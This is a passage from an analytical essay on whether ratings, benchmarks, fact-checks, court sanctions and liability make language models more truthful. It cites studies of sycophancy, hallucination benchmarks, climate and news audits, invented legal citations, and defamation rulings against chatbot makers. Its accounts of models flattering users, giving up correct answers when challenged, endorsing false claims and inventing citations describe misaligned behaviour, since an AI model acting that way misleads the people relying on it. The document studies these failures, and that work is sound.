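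By this measure, every base model deferred to a claim placed before the question. The base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 cases (ten such comparisons for each of five pairs of base and released models on four datasets), the direction was the same before and after later training. Some of this isn't deference, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's recommendation.

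The models' tendency to back down in conversation had a different origin. After a model answered correctly, the researchers replied that they didn't think that was right and asked if it was sure. The base models mostly kept their answers, abandoning at most a fifth in nearly every group of questions. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence and 6–52% of those they had given with the highest confidence. When the reply named a wrong option, the later versions switched to it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the same suggestion came before the question.

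This behaviour appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and before any training on preferences. In the Tulu 3 family, the fine-tuned version gave in to users most often, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo-2 family, the problem grew at each training stage. Ratings therefore can't be the only cause, although the example answers may also reflect what people like. These results come from small models that answer with a single letter, so they may not apply to models that reason at length before answering. One released model, Qwen2.5, kept about three quarters of its firmest answers when a user named an alternative, which suggests that different training can reduce the problem.

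### Do raters really prefer agreement?

These sycophancy tests measure whether a model changes its answer, not whether people like the change. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none tested how people perceive the answers.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three collections of ratings. HH-RLHF contains the choices of paid crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena the votes of people using a public website, and Community Alignment the choices of annotators in five countries. The researchers used a language model to judge how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. The model's judgments matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples. The table shows how much more often raters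 preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for validation is weak overall, and much of it occurs where the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this undermines the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. I would put more weight on the differences between datasets. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured validation, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly opposed it.

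The people, questions and instructions all differed, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the different results. But approval evidently depends on who gives it and what they think they are judging.

Even a weak preference for agreement can matter, because optimisation amplifies it. A reward model could also learn to favour agreement from examples where the user's claim is valid, and then favour agreement with false claims too.

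Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Shapira and colleagues suggest using feedback from explicit rules or other models to avoid human bias. But when the Meta team trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, its rate of inappropriate agreement ended about 3 percentage points higher than with rubrics that played those values down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows only that it can happen. Inappropriate agreement can also rise without further training. Placing a matching profile of the user before the question raised it by 7 points across 14 models.

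### Can people recognise a false answer?

Raters who want the truth can reward it only if they recognise it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, using difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. The experiments show that people can become more confident as their answers become less accurate, and a confident user has little reason to click thumbs-down. Because of how the questions were designed, the results don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

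Ratings can even favour falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people rated a chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories more positively than one that debunked them. The chatbot that argued for them also left people with more trust in AI. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would have rewarded it for promoting conspiracy theories. A later correction reversed the effect on people's beliefs, so ratings collected after it might have been quite different.

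### Ratings with more information or more time

Approval should be a better guide to truth when raters have something at stake, can consult sources, or have seen the outcome. Marcoccia and colleagues tested stakes by rewarding accurate answers and penalising wrong ones. Participants then sought and followed the AI's advice less and answered more accurately. They also declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

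McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026) describes a Penn State experiment on access to sources. It reports that users trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was badly wrong, and that tools for checking its claims could make them more sceptical. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that there were 477 participants and that only about half used the check.

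Half might be enough to change what a model learns. Suppose raters who don't check prefer an agreeable falsehood to a correction 62% of the time, as in the earlier example, and raters who do check prefer it 10% of the time. If a share $f$ of raters check, the falsehood wins a fraction

$$0.62(1-f)+0.10f$$

of comparisons. This drops below one half once $f$ exceeds about 23%, and the reward then favours the correction. With half of raters checking, the falsehood would win only 36% of the time. The calculation assumes that people check every topic equally often. If they check only claims they already doubt, the reward will still favour the falsehoods that most people believe. Neither experiment used its participants' judgements to train a model, so this remains a prediction.

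Expert raters are not always reliable. The physicians in the first Penda Health study often disagreed about what counted as an error. Experts can also share a mistaken belief, and collecting more ratings won't correct it. On political questions, some systems try to reduce shared bias by counting a rating only when people from opposing camps agree on it.

When users rate an answer after acting on it, such as by running the suggested code or tasting the cake, they report what happened as well as their impression. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its initial account of the GPT-4o episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It gave no results for the new approach, and users may stay satisfied for months even if the advice was false.

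Whether delaying a rating helps depends on what the user learns in the meantime. A programmer whose code crashes learns of the mistake immediately, but a patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will probably recover anyway and may credit the drug.

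## Measured error rates of released models, by domain

Most of the training experiments described so far used small open models. The best-known chatbots run on larger ones, and their developers publish little about the rewards used in training. Outsiders can still measure how often those models are wrong by asking them questions with known answers or by auditing what they write about current events.

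*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, tested 36 models on 6,000 questions. These covered 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The models had no web search or other tools, and were told in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model marked each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coke made from coal, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is incorrect.

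### Two ways to count the errors

Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The benchmark's index and its hallucination rate are

$$\text{index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, and declines 5. Its index is −5 and its hallucination rate is 50/55, or 91%. A second model that gets 40 right and 3 wrong, and declines 57, has an index of 37 and a hallucination rate of 3/60, or 5%.

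The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, so it measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it should have declined. Someone who has just received an answer wants to know the chance that it is wrong, which is instead the share of wrong answers among all the answers the model gave. For the two models above, that share is 50 in 95 (53%) and 3 in 43 (7%).

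The index deducts one point for each error, the penalty Kalai and colleagues proposed for a confidence target of one half. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 in November 2025. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

The table shows four models from the original test and the leader on the current version, which was released in October 2026. The 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some entries are calculated from the published figures, so they are approximate.

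| Model | Right (% of questions) | Wrong (% of questions) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong (% of right and wrong answers) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 48 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 39 | 64 | 50 | just above 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39 | 49 | 81 | 56 | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 26 | 58 | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort (2026) | 79 | 12 | 57 | 13 | 67 |

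Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of 2025, but it declined most questions, and more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to far fewer questions than Claude 4.1 Opus, but it had a higher hallucination rate because, when it couldn't get a question right, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Looking only at the hallucination rate would make it seem that Anthropic's models had become less reliable.

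Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the current version, at 4%. They therefore gave wrong answers to at most 4% of the questions, compared with about 12% for Fable. But the top three places on the index all belong to Fable at different effort settings, the lowest of them with 64 points, so neither Gemini model can have answered more than about two thirds of the questions correctly. (Third place for the lowest hallucination rate goes to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.)

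Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 3 points per error, which corresponds to a confidence target of 75%, Fable's score would drop from 67 to about 43, while either Gemini model would lose at most 8 points. Jackson and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty to half a point in a future version.

### From 5 points to 67 in a year

The top score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 67 in the current version. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. That change alone would make the rise understate the improvement.

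The original selection of questions creates a bias in the opposite direction. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team tested them on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. Models sometimes miss a question by bad luck, so choosing questions partly because the tested models missed them makes those models look somewhat worse than a fresh set of equal difficulty would. Later models weren't used in the selection, so they don't have this disadvantage. This may account for a few points of the rise, but is unlikely to account for all 62.

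Leaked questions don't seem to explain the rise either. The team published 600 of the original 6,000 questions and kept the rest private. If developers had trained on the public questions, their models should score higher on them. But when version 1.1 launched, 86 models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

### Do better-checked fields have fewer errors?

If Wei's rule extends to truthfulness, models should make fewer errors in software engineering than in law. AA-Omniscience covers both domains, so it seems well suited to testing this prediction.

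In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis shows the domain scores in a chart that colours the best model in each field green and the worst red, whatever their actual scores. A law firm can use the chart to choose a model, but readers can't tell from it whether models in general make more mistakes about law than about software. The chart for version 1.1 works the same way.

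The raw domain scores wouldn't show how reliability differs between domains either, because of how the team selected the questions. Suppose models correctly answer 95% of ordinary questions about software engineering and 70% of those about law. If the question writers discard whatever most models get right, they will discard far more software questions than legal ones. Models could then score near 40% on both sets, despite being more reliable in software engineering.

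The second filter is for ambiguity. Every question must have one short, exact answer. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" failed that test, so the agent changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about the output of the Bingham Canyon copper mine at a certain copper price. This makes the marking dependable, but it removes the claims that make some fields hard to check in the first place. Lawyers argue about whether a precedent covers a new set of facts. The benchmark instead asks which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*. (Nor does it test whether a model will invent a citation when it drafts a brief.)

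In software, the problem is almost the reverse. One question asks which version of NumPy, a library for numerical computing, first let users pass an empty list to a certain function. A test suite rewards a model for writing a program that runs correctly, which the model can do without knowing when the feature appeared. So even if exact checkers had made models much more truthful about what a program does, questions like this could miss the improvement.

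A fairer comparison would sample the questions people actually ask in each field, including the ambiguous ones. But experts in some fields would disagree more than in others about which answers to ambiguous questions are wrong, and the measured error rates would partly reflect those disagreements.

### Three kinds of climate question

Comparing different kinds of question within one subject avoids some of these problems. UNESCO and University College London did this in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, the researchers tested 33 models on nine sets of climate and environmental questions, including two they developed for the study.

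| Task | Accuracy | Whose score |
|---|---|---|
| Answering textbook-style questions | 88–96% | Best models |
| Judging whether evidence supports a claim | 71–77% | Best models |
| Predicting the effect of one policy | up to 94.5% | Best result |
| Comparing two policies together with the sum of their separate effects | 33.8% | Average of the models |

In *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, Heath (2026) reports that climate scientists also read the models' longer explanations and judged them comparable to PhD-level work. The models did well at restating textbook material but worse at deciding what a given piece of evidence implies.

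The models averaged 33.8% on combined policies, close to the 33.3% expected from random guessing. The question has three possible answers, because two policies together can achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. Some models may have done better than chance and others worse. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports 94.5% for single policies, but that is a best result, not an average, so the gap between the two scores exaggerates how much harder the combined-policy task is.

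The models did poorly on these questions even though a checker exists. The researchers compared the answers with En-ROADS, a simulator from Climate Interactive and MIT Sloan that estimates how policies and technologies would affect emissions and warming. The simulator can improve a model only if someone uses it. A developer could run it during training and reward the model for matching it. The model would then probably get much better at these questions, but it would have learned to predict En-ROADS. The reference answers concern temperatures in 2100, so nobody can yet compare the simulator with the real outcome.

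The researchers also tested five of the models in 13 languages, which helps separate the effect of how easy a claim is to check from the effect of how much text about it a model was trained on. allAfrica (2026) reports that the models averaged 88.6% in English and did about as well in Spanish, French and Portuguese. They averaged 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. The language of a question doesn't change how easily a climate scientist could check that carbon dioxide warms the planet, so ease of checking doesn't explain the ten-point gap between English and Swahili. The researchers point to the amount and quality of training text in each language. Developers may also collect fewer ratings and corrections from Swahili speakers, so weaker feedback could also be part of the cause.

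### One objection is often enough

A model that answers correctly may still abandon the answer when the user objects. In the climate study, researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models. They began with plain disagreement, then claimed to be experts, and finally offered fabricated evidence. All 15 models gave way, and some endorsed false claims, including that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

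Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under this pressure, and *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first disagreement. If those concessions account for the same share of the lost accuracy, a user who expresses doubt without offering any evidence lowers the model's accuracy by about 25 to 28 points. A score of 88% or more on neutral questions therefore overestimates how often a sceptical user will end up with the right answer.

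The small models that Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested also backed down easily, but they answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The climate study extends the finding to larger models. It doesn't establish the cause, which could be user ratings, imitated conversations or both. The challenged answers were all correct, so we can't tell how well the models distinguish true objections from false ones. A model that always backed down would fail this test completely, but it would also correct every mistake that a well-informed user pointed out. A more useful measure would be the difference between how often a model backs down when an objection is true and how often it does so when the objection is false.

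### News and politics

News changes faster than climate science, and a correct answer can be out of date within hours. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC examined how chatbots handle news. According to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*, 22 public media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, gave chatbots access to their content and asked about specific stories. They found problems in about 45% of the answers. Popular Information adds that the study used 30 core questions about stories of global interest.

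The chatbots could read the broadcasters' articles, so a lack of sources can't explain most of these faults. Reading the right article doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* describes a case in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot confused a court reporter with the defendants and accused the journalist of the crimes in the stories. A crude check against the source articles might accept that accusation, because the journalist's name and the crimes appear on the same page.

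The 45% is a rate for answers, which often contain many claims, so it can't be compared directly with an error rate for single facts. If each of ten claims in an answer had an independent 94% chance of being free of problems, about 46% of the answers would still contain at least one problem. The rate also comes from a list of 30 questions, which can't represent the almost unlimited range that chatbots answer. Before the international study, the BBC had cautioned in a study of its own that the overall "scale and scope of errors" was unknown. The Decoder suggested also measuring how often people make the same kinds of mistake, which would show whether 45% is high for news summaries in general.

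A larger sample is available for political claims because fact-checkers have been publishing verdicts for years. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had rated the claims over 18 years, and each model had to predict the site's rating on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models struggled even though many of the ratings had been public for years and could have been in their training text.

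This test includes the kind of question that AA-Omniscience filters out, so its marking is less certain. If PolitiFact rated a claim one step above the bottom of its scale and a model chose the bottom step, the answer counts as an error, even though both ratings mean the claim is false. A second fact-checker might have chosen the model's rating.

The British charity Full Fact runs a much smaller audit, but its staff read the answers themselves. For its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers and data scientists asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff compared the responses with reference answers and scored them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes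 giving a balanced account of democratic questions.

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the sensitive questions. Their mistakes tended to come from missing context. Some answers presented an old policy or figure as current. Others applied one UK nation's rule to all four, which could mislead someone about a benefit or a right. One model lapsed into incoherence.

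Ten weeks of daily questions produce about 1,540 answers per chatbot, but on only 22 subjects. The repetition helps show that a chatbot can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, which a single round of testing would miss. It adds very little evidence about how often chatbots are wrong on other subjects, because a wrong answer about voter ID repeated for 70 days reflects a single gap in a model's knowledge.

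### Did feedback cause any of the changes?

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests the ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. The Decoder reports that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 18% of cases in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of cases in which they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

If every remaining answer corrected the claim, the rate of corrections rose from 51% to 65%. The chatbots therefore became more likely both to correct a falsehood and to repeat one. Their score would have barely changed, from 33 to 30, under a system like AA-Omniscience's that adds a point for each correction and subtracts one for each falsehood repeated. The headline that misinformation had doubled is accurate, but corrections also increased by more than a quarter.

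The chatbots gained real-time web search during that year, which seems to be why they stopped declining to answer. But their developers also released new models and changed the instructions and training, and NewsGuard tested the chatbots on false claims from a different year's news. The two audits only measure the error rate on two dates, so they can't show how much each of these changes contributed to the difference.

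Full Fact (2026) tried to observe the effect of one kind of feedback, a published correction. It reported in August that it had asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after publishing its own articles on them. The subjects included AI-generated images, wars and supposed royal quarrels. Several models gave misinformation both times.

This result is a reason not to assume that a public correction will reach the people who ask a chatbot. The corrections may still have had some effect, since some answers could have improved while others stayed wrong. But even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the corrections, because other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime. Full Fact could isolate the effect of its own articles by choosing at random which of two similar claims to write about first, then asking the chatbots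 about both before the second article appears. Any extra improvement on the first claim would be the effect of the article.

Such an experiment would measure whether a chatbot finds and relies on a correction when it searches the web. It would not show whether feedback in training made the model more truthful, which only developers can test on their commercial models. They would have to put two copies of a model, trained with a difference in only one reward, through the same audit. This would be a cleaner version of AbstentionBench's comparison of the Tulu 3 training stages.

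## False citations and the courts

Full Fact's published corrections cost the chatbots' developers nothing, but a court can make someone pay for a false statement. A judge can fine a lawyer for citing a case that an AI model invented, and a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses can sue its developer. Whether this feedback makes models more truthful depends partly on who pays and what they can change.

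### A case can exist and still be bad law

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers relied on at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents, records a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. A search of a legal database would have shown within minutes that the cases did not exist.

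The nonprofit Free Law Project offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones and flags those it can't find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists three mistakes that this search misses. A real case may not support the point it is cited for, and someone has to read the case to find out. A later court may have overturned the decision, which lawyers usually check with a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. The argument may also hurt the client, for example by conceding too much, and only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice.

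A database can't show whether a new argument is good law. A court decides that months later, if at all, since it may rule for the same party on other grounds. A higher court may then reverse the decision. Rewarding a model for winning cases would therefore give it slow and noisy feedback.

Citation searches are fast and nearly exact, but a filing can pass one without becoming more accurate. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer learned that quotations in a filing did not appear in the real cases it cited. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court imposed a $2,500 penalty in November 2026. A model trained only to cite cases that exist could similarly learn to attach real cases to points they don't support.

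### Tests of legal research tools

Companies that sell AI to lawyers try to prevent invented citations by having the model search case law before it answers. In 2024 tests, Magesh and colleagues found that such tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The models and products have since changed, but the results show that access to real cases was not enough to prevent hallucinations at the time. Charlotin later compared vendors' old and new marketing and concluded that most had overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly, as beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports.

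More recent evidence concerns errors that are harder to spot. In 2026, the legal AI company Harvey used real court records to test AI-written briefs. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or conceded points unnecessarily. The two studies measured different things, so we can't tell from them whether total errors have fallen.

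### What the tracker counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, usually fake citations, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out fabrications that no court discussed.

The database listed 212 cases worldwide on 16 July 2025, according to a mailing-list post (Jones, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*). It listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 23 November 2026 it had reached 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The total rose elevenfold in 16 months, although some of that growth came from Charlotin finding older decisions.

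Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the list on 12 October, when the list contained 2,184 cases. The United States accounted for 1,492 of them. People representing themselves were involved in 885 of the US cases and lawyers in 587. US lawyers were involved in 4 cases in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem of false citations "shows no sign of abating". Robert's quarterly figures have since fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

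Some of this decline may disappear as earlier cases are added to the database. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and Robert's article, but only 117 cases belonged to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have come from earlier quarters. The fall from the first quarter to the third is therefore better evidence of a decline than the apparent sharp drop in the fourth, though the third-quarter figure could still rise.

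### Why the count can't measure the effect of sanctions

Canada's National Magazine (2026) reported that Canadian courts and tribunals had flagged fictitious citations in 7 decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 by 13 April 2026. It concluded that no institutional response had slowed the curve. But the curve could have risen even if the responses were working. The expected number of recorded cases is roughly

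$$N\times h\times d,$$

where $N$ is the number of filings written with AI, $h$ is the share that contain invented material, and $d$ is the chance that a court notices and discusses it. Suppose that $N$ quadruples and $d$ doubles, while sanctions make lawyers careful enough to halve $h$. The count still quadruples.

Use has clearly risen. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably risen too, since judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for false citations and have software to help. A falling count is just as ambiguous, because better models would lower $h$ even if judges had fined no one.

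Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares 955 documented incidents with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or about one incident per 42,000 cases. This low rate doesn't measure the risk of filing an unchecked AI draft, because most of those cases may have involved no AI and nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed.

Researchers could get better evidence by auditing court filings the way *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited scientific papers. That study checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 were invented. Researchers could check random court filings from before and after a court began requiring lawyers to verify their citations. Comparing these with filings from courts without such a rule would help separate the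 effect of the rule from the effect of better models.

### What lawyers pay

Most of the 587 entries involving US lawyers don't record a heavy punishment. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of them and a monetary amount in 158. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these figures include awards of the other side's legal fees. In June 2026, for example, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

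The penalty often depends on what the lawyer does after someone notices the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error set a baseline for the consequences, while delay, concealment and blaming others often affected how severe they became. This gives lawyers a reason to be honest about mistakes, but it doesn't directly make models produce fewer of them.

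Judges also disagree about how to respond to invented citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations.

A $3,000 fine may be enough to make lawyers search for a citation but not to make them read the case. Suppose one unchecked brief in twenty contains an invented citation, and courts catch half of those briefs. The expected fine per unchecked brief is then $0.05\times0.5\times\$3{,}000=\$75$. An automatic search costs less than that, but reading every cited decision could take hours. Many lawyers will still read the cases to protect their reputation and licence and to meet their duty to the client. But if the fine were the only incentive, many misdescribed cases would go unchecked, as Catalini and colleagues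 would predict.

Most of this feedback doesn't identify the model that made the mistake. In 466 of the 587 entries, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Around 57 entries name ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 name Claude, and some 30 to 40 name products made for lawyers. A developer could use the cases that name a tool as training examples, but wouldn't know how many of the other errors came from its own model. Sanctions may still influence developers indirectly if lawyers switch to tools that invent fewer cases. Charlotin's explanation for the recent decline is compatible with that, but customers also had other reasons to want accurate tools.

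### When someone sues the developer

A developer pays damages for its model's false statements only if a court holds it responsible. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued after the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and it falsely stated that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The case was apparently the first to allege that a chatbot had produced defamatory content, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

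In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes the order at length and explains that Walters lost on three grounds. First, the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen OpenAI's warnings and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Second, Walters failed to show that OpenAI had been careless, or that it had acted with "actual malice", which the law required for some of his claims. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

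Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that the model would make mistakes. The court answered that this reasoning would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been. It wanted evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and Walters had none. Evans and colleagues proposed a similar standard. Goldman points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it. If warnings are enough to defeat such claims, a developer can also protect itself without making its model more accurate.

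A regional court in Munich took a much stricter view of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. In May 2026, LG München I (2026) issued an interim injunction for two related publishing companies after an overview linked them to scams and "subscription traps". The publishers argued that the overview had mixed in information about unrelated firms. Google replied that it was only displaying other people's information, so it was liable only after being alerted to an obvious violation. The court treated the overview as Google's own content. Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the prohibited claims.

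According to *KI Flash* (2026), an analysis by the law firm SKW Schwarz, the court relied on the overview being written in its own words, giving advice, and containing claims found in none of its sources. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users can verify an answer themselves. In *Walters*, by contrast, the reader's ability to check had helped OpenAI.

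The two rulings aren't direct opposites. Walters sued over a statement that one sceptical journalist had read, while the publishers wanted to stop Google from showing false claims to anyone who searched for them. The law was different too, and the Munich ruling isn't final. Google told the press it would appeal, according to Security Management (2026).

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about overviews that recommended cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz notes that those overviews largely kept to information in the search results and linked each statement to a result. If other courts make the same distinction, developers will have a reason to keep answers close to their sources. That would discourage made-up claims but, like a reward based on retrieved documents, would do little about errors that the sources share. Google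 could also reduce its risk by not showing overviews about companies.

### Did the threat of liability change the product?

The Munich judgment contains some evidence that a false answer changed. The publishers complained on 2 February 2026. They told the court that a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Google asked for more information on 24 February. By the time the court ruled, the same search produced a different overview, with an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

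Google's answer to this one search had changed from making the false accusation to correcting it. The judgment came later, so it can't have caused the change. The complaint or the lawsuit may have prompted it, but Google attributed it to a revision "through machine learning", which could have been a routine update. The court still granted the injunction. As SKW Schwarz explains, the court thought removing one answer was not enough because the system could generate similar claims again.

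There seems to be no published evidence that the ruling made AI Overviews more accurate about other companies. Researchers could look for an effect by running the same searches about a few hundred randomly chosen firms in Germany and Austria over several months. They would need to record both how often an overview appeared and how often it was wrong, since Google could reduce false statements by showing fewer overviews. Even then, a change Google made in both countries at once would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary improvement to its model.

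## Claims that no outcome settles

Some claims cannot be checked by looking them up, as a judge can do with a citation, or by waiting for a result, as with a forecast. Language models make such claims when they explain why inflation fell, call a law discriminatory, judge a philosophical argument or describe how they reached an answer. To train models on these claims, developers need some other signal, which may measure agreement or persuasiveness instead of truth.

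### Causes in a history that happened once

Suppose inflation in a country falls from 8% to 3% in the two years after its central bank raises interest rates. One model credits the rate rise with four of the five points and cheaper energy with the fifth. Another model reverses the numbers. To find out which is closer, economists would need the difference

$$Y_{\text{rise}}-Y_{\text{no rise}},$$

where $Y$ is inflation in the same country over the same two years, with and without the rate rise. They can observe only the first of these. If both models had forecast 3%, a reward for accurate forecasts would treat them identically, although at least one explanation is badly wrong.

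Some causal claims are easier to check. If a government gives a new benefit to randomly chosen towns, the other towns show roughly what would have happened without it. But this comparison measures an average effect across many towns, and a single decision, such as one country's declaration of war, has no comparison group. A developer could reward a model for agreeing with historians or with a simulator, but the model would then learn to predict the historians or the simulator, as with the climate simulator En-ROADS.

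### When the judges disagree about the words

A survey can measure how many voters lack photo ID, but it can't settle whether a law requiring ID at polling stations is "voter suppression" or "election security." Two people can accept every figure in the survey and still choose different labels because they disagree about how much harm, or what motive, the label requires.

Training on ratings can hide this disagreement. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that uses one of the labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, that gives the majority's label a reward advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. Under the formula that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy, a model that starts by using each label half the time ends up using the majority's label with probability

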